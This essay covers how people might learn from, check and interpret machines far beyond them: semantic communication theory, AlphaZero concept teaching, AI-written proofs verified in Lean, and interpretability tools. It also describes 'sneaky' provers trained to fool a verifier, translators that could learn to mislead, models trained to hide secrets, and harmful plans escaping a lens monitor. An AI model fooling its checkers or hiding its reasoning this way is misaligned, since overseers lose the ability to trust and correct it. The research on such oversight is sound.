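In one version, people build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They never study disease, because no ant could have set them that task, and the colonies collapse when an infection arrives. In another, people get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies to have more to kill. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they had no idea that an anteater farm was possible.

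Tighter rules don't solve the problem. If people may only give the ants information, they can tell them where to find food but can't explain what a fungus is. If people may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal treatment.

Finally, a council of people tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that people understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts this question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be the kind of ant we know.

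The chapter shows how badly people might do if a machine were as far beyond them as they are beyond ants. Conitzer assumes this gap and doesn't try to prove that it will arise. Unlike ants, people have a language in which others can teach them new ideas, so a person who has never heard of algebra can learn it from a book. The researcher Katja Grace has argued that the lack of such a language is also why people don't trade with ants.

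Conitzer considers the possibility that there is "not much further to go" beyond human intelligence, though he doubts it. If so, a superintelligent machine might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, or as a few generations could by working together. People could then still contribute to decisions, with a lot of effort and help, because ideas that seemed beyond them would only need a very long explanation. He is sceptical partly because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence. He also notes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work.

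But quantum physics is also encouraging. Physicists may be unable to picture what it describes, but they can calculate with the theory, teach it to 20-year-olds and use it to design lasers. If a machine's ideas were no stranger than that, people could learn to use them and check their predictions. Nobody knows whether stranger ideas exist, and argument alone probably can't settle the question. Experiments that try to teach people a machine's concepts are likely to be more informative.

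### Talking without a shared language

One party can get useful answers from another without sharing its concepts or even a language. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) worked out how much a weak party can learn this way from a far more powerful one. They imagine Alice, an extraterrestrial with unlimited computing power, and Bob, who has only an ordinary computer. Bob wants the answer to a hard yes-or-no question, but he doesn't know how to ask Alice or how to read her reply.

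Alice has to be helpful, meaning that some possible user could quickly get correct answers from her, whatever anyone had said to her before. Bob needn't be that user. This definition excludes an Alice who never replies. It also excludes one who secretly flips a coin before each reply to decide whether "yes" will mean yes or no, because nobody could rely on what she said.

Bob then proceeds by trial and error:

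1. He picks a candidate interpreter, a program that turns his questions into signals for Alice and turns her signals back into answers.
2. Through this interpreter, he asks Alice to prove that the answer to his question is yes. He then asks her to prove that it is no.
3. If one of the proofs passes his checks, he accepts that answer. If neither does, he tries another interpreter.

An interpreter is a string of bits, so Bob can list every possible one, starting with the shortest. Because some of them would run forever, he works in rounds instead of waiting for each to finish. In round five, for example, he might run the first interpreter for five steps, the second for four, and so on down to the fifth for one. Every interpreter eventually gets as much time as it needs. A wrong one wastes his time but will almost never fool him, because Alice's garbled replies would have to form a convincing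 proof of something false.

Juba and Sudan proved that this works for every question in a class called PSPACE, with any Alice who is helpful on the hardest questions in that class. They also proved that, for questions outside PSPACE, no method works with every helpful Alice.

PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts at most 40 moves. If there are ten choices at each move, there are 10⁴⁰ possible games, far too many for any computer to play through. Playing through them wouldn't take much memory, though, because the computer could erase most of its notes on one game before it started the next.

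### Checking what you can't work out

Bob can't check Alice's answer by repeating her work, but he can use an interactive proof, in which a weaker party tests a stronger party's claim by asking random questions.

In a small example, Alice claims that the values of x + y + xy, when x and y can each be 0 or 1, add up to 6. The four values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the correct total is 5. Bob asks her for a formula that gives the subtotal for any x, which is the result with y = 0 plus the result with y = 1. The correct formula is 3x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 4 when x is 1, for a total of 5. To defend her 6, Alice has to invent another formula, such as 4x + 1, which gives 1 and 5.

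Bob now picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 10, and works out that subtotal himself. He gets 10 + 21 = 31, but Alice's formula gives 41, so he knows she is wrong. The two formulas agree only when x is 0, so he had a 1 in 101 chance of missing the error.

Bob could add four numbers without this method, but with 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ results to add. He can still check the total in about 100 rounds if he deals with one variable at a time and picks his random numbers from a larger range. Around 1990, computer scientists proved that interactive proofs exist for every question in PSPACE and for no others.

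So Bob can be almost certain that an answer is right even though he could never have read all the work behind it. In the same way, if a machine's explanation were too long to follow in a lifetime, people could question the machine instead. But Bob learns only that the answer is right, and he may still have no idea why.

Bob's ability to check answers also limits what he can learn from Alice. For questions outside PSPACE, Alice may know the answer and want to share it, but Bob has no reliable way to tell a good interpreter from one that swaps "yes" and "no". *Universal Semantic Communication* (Sudan, 2009) sketches a proof. Suppose Alice's replies, as Bob hears them, always end the conversation as quickly as possible. A computer with a reasonable amount of memory could then work out the whole conversation, including Bob's final answer. If that answer were always right, the computer could answer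 the question without Alice, so the question would be in PSPACE.

Sudan compares this with cryptography, where a user understands the other party but doesn't trust it. Here, Bob may trust Alice completely but doesn't understand her. The limit is the same in both cases. Bob's checks would also protect him if Alice lied, which is useful because someone who gets a strange reply from a machine may not know whether the reply is a lie or they have misread it.

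### What guessing costs

Each extra bit doubles the number of interpreters that Bob may have to try. The table shows how long Bob would take to try every interpreter of a given length at a million per second.

| Length of interpreter | Number to try | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 bits | about 1.2 quintillion | 37,000 years |
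| 80 bits | about 1.2 septillion | 38 billion years |

Eighty bits is only about ten letters of ordinary text. An interpreter for anything like a human language would be far longer.

A cleverer search can't always avoid this. Suppose Alice ignores every message that doesn't begin with a secret password of k bits. She still counts as helpful, because someone who knows the password can use her, but Bob may have to try 2ᵏ passwords. Juba and Sudan proved that no general method avoids this exponential search time unless computers like Bob's could answer PSPACE questions without help, which few experts believe. It would be much faster if someone who already understood both of them gave Bob the interpreter.

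Most speakers don't hide behind passwords, though. Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, measured how far the two sides' expectations overlap. Let P(m) be the probability that Bob gives to some way of talking to Alice, and Q(m) the probability that Alice expects it. Their agreement is:

α = the sum of min(P(m), Q(m)) over all ways of talking m

Say Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that English will work and a 90% chance that he needs a number code. Alice expects English half the time and French the other half. Their expectations overlap only on English, where the smaller figure is 10%, so α is 0.1. If Alice deals quickly with the users she expects, the time Bob needs grows roughly with the square of 1/α, so he might need about a hundred times as long as if they agreed completely.

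Today's language models overlap heavily with people in how they communicate because they learned from human text. If their ways of communicating drifted far enough from human ones, the effort needed to communicate could rise very fast, because this overlap, α, can become tiny. For a random 20-bit password, α is about one in a million.

### When the goal isn't a proof

Sudan acknowledges that few people want to ask an alien about PSPACE, so *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extends the approach to a much wider range of goals. The user needs a way to tell whether it is making progress. For example, a computer that doesn't know what format a printer uses can try one after another until the page comes out right. The researchers wanted to show that this is possible, but they don't recommend building real systems this way.

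Conitzer's ants could in principle do something similar. They can't understand a fungus, but if they could tell whether fewer ants were dying, they could keep trying signals until people did something that helped. They might get their antifungal treatment without learning what an infection is. They would need to check the right thing, though. If they counted dead anteaters instead, they would mistake the anteater farms for a success.

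People could face the same difficulty with a far more capable machine. They can usually tell whether a treatment has cured an infection, and if it hasn't, they can try another. A plan whose effects will take 50 years to appear is much harder to check. Trial and error also works only when people can recover from the mistakes, and they might not recover if a machine misunderstood a request to change the climate.

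Even when the method works, it is debatable whether Bob has learned Alice's language. Sudan says that formally he hasn't, but functionally he has, because he can now use her to answer questions he couldn't answer alone. If Alice consistently used "left" to mean right and "clockwise" to mean anticlockwise, the two might talk sensibly for years without noticing.

The theorem shows that a shared goal and a reliable way to check can replace a shared language. But the number of trials grows exponentially with the length of the interpreter that the weaker party has to find, increasing about a thousandfold for every ten bits. Keeping a common language is therefore usually far less work than losing it and searching for a new one.

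## Have people learned from machines that surpass them?

In at least two fields, chess and mathematics, people have learned from machines that surpass them. In chess, researchers had to extract the ideas from a program that can't talk. In mathematics, AI models now write out their proofs, and experts have spent weeks working out why some of these proofs work.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

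AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without using human games. It produces moves and an estimate of who is winning, but no explanations. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The study, published in *PNAS* in 2025, is the best direct test so far of whether people can learn a machine's concepts.

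When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations and favours one. The researchers took the activation vectors for positions in the favoured line, z⁺, and for positions in lines that AlphaZero rated lower, z⁻. They then searched for a list of numbers, v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. (The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results.) The product gives each position a score for whatever v stands for. If v stood for how much room White's pieces have, for example, the favoured line would be the one that keeps White's pieces freer. Many lists can pass this test, so the researchers chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero and removes irrelevant detail.

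Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in human games and in AlphaZero's own games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

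The grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's chosen continuations for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, before solving new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles per round |
|---|---|---|---|
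| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a black pawn could attack it, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen. The detour tempts Black to advance the pawn, which leaves a weakness near Black's king, though it looks like a wasted move. The grandmaster called it clever. The same player went from solving none of four puzzles on that concept to solving two of four.

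These numbers are small. The fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before, and the whole group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles. The researchers did make that comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions. Some lessons also failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept, but didn't find its move in a new puzzle afterwards. Players also sometimes mentioned the right move in their notes but chose another.

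Still, people could pick up some of AlphaZero's ideas from a few examples, even though it had learned chess without human games or books. We can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn this way, because the researchers kept only the ideas that another program could learn quickly. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, and an average club player might have learned nothing.

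### Training a model to be checkable

Nobody trained AlphaZero to make its ideas easy to follow. Developers can train a language model to do this, and an experiment at OpenAI showed the drawbacks of that training as well as what happens without it.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

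The researchers then set up a game between this kind of model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which might have had a thousandth of the prover's computing in its initial training. Each round went as follows:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that did.
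3. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples, trained a fresh verifier and began again.

The reward depended on how the verifier's score for a solution compared with the average for the same problem. Suppose a solution scores 3 points above average. In the helpful role, the prover earns 3 points if the solution is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, these rewards are reversed. The prover loses 1 point for any solution that scores below average, right or wrong, so a helpful prover gains nothing from a correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier.

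The verifier became harder to fool. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack the researchers tried, each lasting up to 8,000 training steps. Attacks on a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power still worked until the fourth round.

People also benefited, although they had played no part in the game. By the end of training, they could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could before it began, and the model solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

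The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Better settings might have helped in both cases. But if the method needs a gap of a certain size, that's a worry for human readers, because models keep improving and people's ability to check them improves much more slowly.

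Later work has found similar trade-offs, such as the monitorability tax in OpenAI's 2025 tests. The 2026 experiments with coin flips and code suggest that the game could work because a solution can usually be both right and clear, in which case the two rewards don't conflict.

Kirchner and colleagues also suggest avoiding the tax by letting a model reason in whatever way works best and then write a separate proof that its answer is correct. OpenAI's mathematical results of autumn 2026 come close to this, except that a computer program often checks the proof instead of a person.

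### Knowing that a proof is correct

Lean is a programming language for proofs. Someone states a theorem in it, and a small program checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the whole proof passes, the theorem is true as stated. The program is far less capable than the model that wrote the proof, but unlike the verifier's judgment in the game, its result doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds.

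Lean can check that a proof is correct, but that doesn't help anyone understand why the theorem is true. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. You can prove this by noting that the next odd number is 2n + 1 and that n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². The proof is complete, but the result may still seem like a coincidence until you picture a square of dots growing by one L-shaped border at a time. The picture also raises new questions, such as what happens with a cube.

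In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses a proof in his own field by an OpenAI model, which started from one of his papers and went beyond the limits of his method. He presumed the proof was correct because there was a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it. OpenAI also released an account of the model's reasoning, which he found interesting but "opaque" because the crucial step was a leap of intuition.

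Someone also has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one people care about. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes a release in which a reader could check 12 statements instead of 249 pages. But a proof that passes in Lean may not be the proof in the accompanying paper.

In September 2026, 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". A check in the proof assistant Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result, Quanta Magazine reports. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof and the written one didn't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who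 studied the written proof during those four weeks was therefore studying an argument that Lean hadn't checked.

Readers can also disagree about how much a correct theorem matters. In October OpenAI gave a 1,147-page manuscript on the mathematical foundations of particle physics to five physicists, who kept it private for a month while they examined it. A hostile blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says that their assessments mainly check whether the Lean statements match the claims in words. It also criticizes the material on the force between quarks for leaving out the physics people want to understand, such as why quarks never appear alone. That criticism is about whether the theorem was worth proving, which Lean can't settle.

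### Working through a proof about waves

A circular ripple moving inwards on a pond piles up at the centre, so a wave can briefly become much higher than it was at the start. The 1991 local smoothing conjecture concerns how much this effect shrinks when you average over a period of time.

Wang (2026) states the conjecture exactly in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*. Mathematicians measure a wave's size using a number p, and a higher p gives more weight to the wave's peaks. If a wave in n dimensions has ripples about 1/R wide, its size at a single later moment can grow by a factor of roughly R to the power (n − 1)(1/2 − 1/p). According to the conjecture, averaging over time lowers that exponent by almost 1/p, provided p is at least 2n/(n − 1). In three dimensions, with p = 4 and R = 10,000, the limit on growth falls from a factor of about 100 to about 10.

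OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October 2026 and formalized it in Lean the next day. The company published a 59-page manuscript on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and says that turning them into scientific understanding takes further work by people.

Wang, who had himself improved on earlier partial results, did some of that work within about a month. He wrote his guide for specialists who may not have seen the proof's main tool, an equation that uses quaternions, a kind of four-part number. He breaks the central argument into three parts and tells readers which calculations to skip at first. He also works through a simpler theorem by the mathematician Denis Serre that uses the same three ingredients.

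The guide also suggests why the method succeeded where others had stalled. When waves overlap, they partly cancel each other out. Older methods track this cancellation through a chain of estimates from one scale to the next, each of which can lose information. OpenAI's proof builds a quantity that includes the overlaps from the start and tracks it almost exactly. Wang offers this only as one possible reason, but Lean can't provide this kind of explanation, and other mathematicians could use it to decide where else to try the method.

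Wang used ChatGPT and Claude to expand the guide's explanations of the machine's proof, connect the proof to familiar techniques and edit the text. Their help doesn't make the guide less useful.

It is also becoming harder to tell whether someone who builds on a proof has understood it, which researchers used to be able to assume. Another paper from November, *The square function estimates for cones in arbitrary dimensions and elliptic quadrics* (2026), cites OpenAI's manuscript and discloses the use of AI in every aspect of the work, from discovery to checking.

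### Where the 9/4 comes from

People came to understand OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication even faster. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two n-by-n grids takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Mathematicians had looked for the smallest possible exponent for decades. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) notes that the best bound before OpenAI's, 2.371177, improved on a much older one only in the third decimal place. In October OpenAI lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25. With that exponent, doubling n multiplies the work by a little under five.

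OpenAI's proof showed that such fast methods exist without building one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, had an explicit method by 30 October. He started from a trick in OpenAI's paper for multiplying one polynomial, A, by several others. (A polynomial is an expression such as 3 + 2z + z².) Instead of multiplying A by P₁, P₂ and P₃ separately, take two differences and combine the results:

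A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) = AP₁ − z²AP₃

The terms with P₂ cancel. In a longer chain, the two remaining products lie far enough apart to be read separately, and the ones in between can then be worked out in turn. So c multiplications give c + 1 products. The gap between the two end products leaves room for the middle part of one more, bringing the count to c + 2.

The price is that the polynomials get slightly longer. In Pass's main example, the number of products grows by a factor of 1 + 2/c and the length by 1 + 3/c. After several more steps, he gets a method for any exponent above

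(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.367, just below the previous record, and with c = 100 it is 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the result approaches 3/2 times 3/2, which is where the 9/4 comes from. The method would save time only on extremely large matrices, so most of what people gain from it is understanding.

Others went further than OpenAI's proof, which covered the complex numbers. On 9 November, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) published a simpler proof, in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, that also works in every number system of the relevant kind. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), from October, did the same and showed that no combination of the ingredients in its proof could give a bound below 9/4.

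On 24 November OpenAI proved that no other method could either. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to compress many networks, each of which checks a list for repeated entries, into one. The result would be smaller than the known minimum for such a network. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove a limit above 2. A Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), notes that the Lean version covers only calculations without division, while the written proof allows it. News reports gave the gist of the proof within days, but following the details will take longer.

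### Is science becoming illegible?

In *The Legibility Problem*, a 2026 essay for Asimov Press, the computational biologist Carter warns that AI systems may make scientific discoveries that people can't understand. The systems may use concepts with no human counterpart, and they may produce far too many results for anyone to read. Carter sees chess as a precedent. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers, but after AlphaZero a human partner no longer improved a computer's play. If AI scientists also begin to work mainly with each other, their ideas could change faster than people can follow.

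So far, mathematics gives little support to the worry about alien concepts. The wave proof builds on recognisable human ideas, and Yuen thought that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew the tricks in the quantum proof. The best candidate for something new may be a proof about needles in four dimensions. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of methods in OpenAI's results, classes the proof as a new framework and reports no match in the literature for one of its main constructions. But the survey also traces that construction to a familiar idea and lists many human results that the proof reuses.

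This is only weak reassurance. The models learned mathematics from human papers, so their early work was likely to resemble ours. People also tend to start by explaining the proofs they can follow, which leaves the strangest ones for later.

The worry about quantity looks much stronger. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. An expert who needed a month to explain each group would take 31 years to explain them all. Mathematicians can divide the work, but OpenAI could produce another batch before they finished. The famous 9/4 result soon had at least four explanations, but a result that interests only a few people may never get one.

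People need to know what a result claims, but they can often use it without knowing why it is true. Carter therefore goes too far when he also claims that people can't use discoveries they can't interpret. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin, his own example, although scientists still don't fully know how it works. Someone could also run an algorithm without understanding its proof of correctness, if Lean had checked that proof.

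People who use a result they don't understand need some other reason to trust it. In mathematics, checking a proof with Lean can provide that reason in a day, whereas a new drug may need years of trials. A biologist who understood why an AI system had proposed a drug could spot a bad idea before anyone tested it on patients, so the lack of an explanation may be a bigger problem in medicine than in mathematics.

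### Asking people to explain the results

Carter's remedy is to build institutions and tools for making machine discoveries understandable, including programs that specialise in explaining them. It is hard to say whether people could trust such programs. Mathematicians and computer scientists have started building the institutions.

In May 2026, before announcing a disproof of a famous conjecture about distances between points, OpenAI shared it with outside mathematicians. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine of them checked the proof, shortened it and commented on it in a companion paper. The paper came out with the announcement, so people could read an explanation from the first day, but it would be hard to find nine experts for each of 372 groups of results.

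By October the company had published the wave proof for anyone to explain. It had also asked a group of computer scientists to write about another result, while releasing the model's output as well. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI won't seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, and that people who write explanations of them will get credit for the explanations. That credit matters because mathematicians have rarely built careers on explaining other people's proofs.

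A different problem for conferences is that authors can now submit important results they don't understand themselves. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027, which its committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Authors may use AI, but each paper needs a video in which one of them explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public, with their authors named. Submissions still rose, from about 800 for each of the two previous conferences to 1,665 on the 2027 list by November.

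A video is better evidence of understanding than a paper, but an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Lance Fortnow reports that a group of theory faculty has suggested a tougher test for academic job applicants. Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any earlier ones, and assess how well the candidate understands them. In an interview, they can ask questions the candidate hasn't prepared for.

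## Can machines translate other machines for us?

Mathematicians could work through OpenAI's proofs because the models had written them in English and in Lean. If the most capable machines reasoned and exchanged messages in vectors, people would need a translator, and the obvious candidate would be another machine. Researchers have worked on this kind of translation, the technical side of mediated retention, since at least 2017.

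### Matching a message to a phrase

A program that translates French into English usually learns from texts that exist in both languages. Nobody has such texts for agents that invent their own code. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) translated such a code without them. They trained agents to play games together, such as driving two cars across a junction when neither can see the other, and let the agents send each other vectors. They coined the word "neuralese" for this private code. They also collected English messages from people in the same situations, and matched each vector to the English phrase that would leave a listener with the most similar beliefs about the speaker's situation.

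Suppose a machine has a different signal for each of three shapes: a large triangle, a small octagon and a large hexagon. Its human partner has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. To translate the hexagon signal, compare the beliefs it produces with those that each word produces:

D = the sum of p(x | signal) · log(p(x | signal) / p(x | word)) over all shapes x

The signal makes a listener certain of the hexagon. "Many" leaves a 50% chance of the hexagon, so D = log(1/0.5), or about 0.69. "Few" rules the hexagon out, which makes D infinite. The best translation is therefore "many". (The full method averages D over the situations in which speakers would use the message.)

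Now suppose the listener only has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small". After hearing "many", it has to guess. After hearing "few", it would pull the right lever, but only because it wrongly believed the shape was a triangle. A translator rewarded only for results could learn to mislead people in this way. Andreas and colleagues therefore chose to preserve beliefs, and proved that this needn't sacrifice much reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a sensible listener loses at most √(2D) on average, so with a D of 0.02 it loses at most 0.2.

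The method worked well for naming colours but only slightly for driving. A simulated human listener used the translated messages to guess which of two situations a driving agent was in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 77% with messages written by people.

Matching also requires people who do the same task as the machine. That's possible at a junction, but nobody has a record of people doing what happens between the layers of a large model. Newer methods rely instead on the English that language models have already learned.

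### Words that a model is ready to say

The "spider" and "Spanish" patterns described earlier came from the J-lens, a tool Anthropic introduced in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains how the tool links a model's internal patterns to words the model may say later.

For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in an activation vector would affect the model's final vectors, both for the current token and for later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a grid of numbers, J. To read a vector h from that layer, they compute

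word scores = W · norm(J · h)

J converts the vector into roughly the form it would take after the last layer, "norm" rescales it, and W gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector makes the model more likely to output at some point. Averaging over many texts picks out tokens the model is generally ready to output, rather than tokens that happen to come next in one text.

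The J-space is the part of a vector that a small number of these word patterns, usually no more than 25, can account for. Claude can use its contents for many purposes. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", Claude changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. Swaps were less reliable in a broader test, where they produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers made the swaps twice as strong. Most failures came when the original word had been only faintly present.

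Removing the strongest J-space patterns ruined Claude's multi-step reasoning and made its summaries and poems worse than those of a smaller, intact model. Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. Its performance on maths problems suffered much less when it wrote out its working, apparently because it could keep intermediate results on the page. If other models work the same way, a lens might recover some of what they stop writing down.

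Anthropic estimates that the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in Claude's internal activity (its activation vectors), which isn't the same as a tenth of its thinking. The researchers split the internal patterns for various concepts into a J-space part, typically 6–7% of the whole, and the rest. When they swapped only the J-space part, the new concept reached Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

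But Claude uses the other nine-tenths too. When it continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks its own lines in about the right place, though no numbers appear in the J-space. They appear when someone asks how long a line is. So Claude can act on information that the J-lens doesn't show. The paper warns that a harmful habit might also work without showing in the J-space if training had reinforced it enough, and it doesn't claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch a dangerous plan.

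The lens also gives only a list of single tokens. A reader can connect "spider", "legs" and "eight" easily enough, but can't tell from "manager", "customer" and "deceive" who is deceiving whom.

### Asking for whole sentences

Other methods train a model to describe activations in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model to answer questions about its activations. A researcher inserts activations from the model under study into the oracle's input and types a question such as "What is the secret word?" The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answers questions about a model's instructions, and in others it guesses the text just before or after the inserted activations.

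Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't need such answers, because a second copy of the model checks each description by trying to rebuild the vector from it. Researchers have tested both methods on models they trained to hide something.

| What the model hid | Method | Success | Other tools for reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret word it gave hints about | Activation oracle | 21% | 4% |
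| A coded instruction it was following | Activation oracle | 59% | 52% |
| The motive behind its odd habits | Natural language autoencoder | 12–15% | under 3% |

The first two rows come from Karvonen and colleagues and the third from Anthropic. They show real progress, but an investigator would still miss a hidden motive six times in seven. Another method doesn't look inside the model, but gets it to complete a sentence such as "The secret is". This method beat the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret that Karvonen and colleagues tested.

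The descriptions contain many errors. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports how accurately Anthropic's translator for Claude Opus 4.6 described the text Claude was reading: 64% of its claims about general themes were right, 28% of those about particular people or things, and 24% of those about details. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that such translators' rate of false claims doesn't fall during training.

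A translator can still be useful if people treat its descriptions as leads. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The translator's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. They could then confirm the problem without trusting the translator.

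*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that some of the answers oracles give are false, some are too vague to be wrong, and some come from inferring the surrounding text, which a person could have read. Asking an oracle how sure it is doesn't help much. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that signs of uncertainty inside a model don't carry over into the confidence it states.

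### Fluent and wrong

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the descriptions Anthropic's method produces can identify a vector without being true. If the second copy can rebuild a vector from a description, the description must contain enough information to identify the vector, just as a numbered cloakroom ticket lets the attendant find a coat even though the number doesn't describe the coat. Two copies that train together could learn to describe every medical text as a recipe, and the second could still rebuild the vectors.

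Autoencoders normally start by imitating summaries that Claude has written. In the Alignment Forum post, researchers asked Claude for false statements instead and used them to start training a translator for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. After full training, 99.3% of the claims in its descriptions were implausible, yet the descriptions let the second copy recover 68% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 70% for a translator that had started normally.

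The normal translator wasn't much better. The share of its claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% as it got better at the task it was rewarded for. Both translators usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that part of a description contributes most to rebuilding the vector. Anthropic's translator for the much larger Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, although it recovered only 61% of the variation. So a good reconstruction score is poor evidence that a description is true.

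A description can score well even if it was written without looking inside the model. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* mentions a test in which a language model that never saw the activation made up a description from the text, and this worked about as well for rebuilding the activation as a description based on the activation itself. A reader might mistake such a description for a report of the model's thoughts when it only summarizes the text.

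Training may remove some of the errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a judge that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. They used it only for a short final stage, because the translator became vague and hedged its claims when trained longer. The judge can't check claims about the model's reasoning, though.

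### How to test a translator

One way to test a translation is to edit it, change the model to match, and see whether the model's output changes as expected. When Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a rhyme about a carrot, it was planning to end on "rabbit", according to its translator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, along with related words. They then turned the original and edited translations back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. The new line ended as they intended about half the time.

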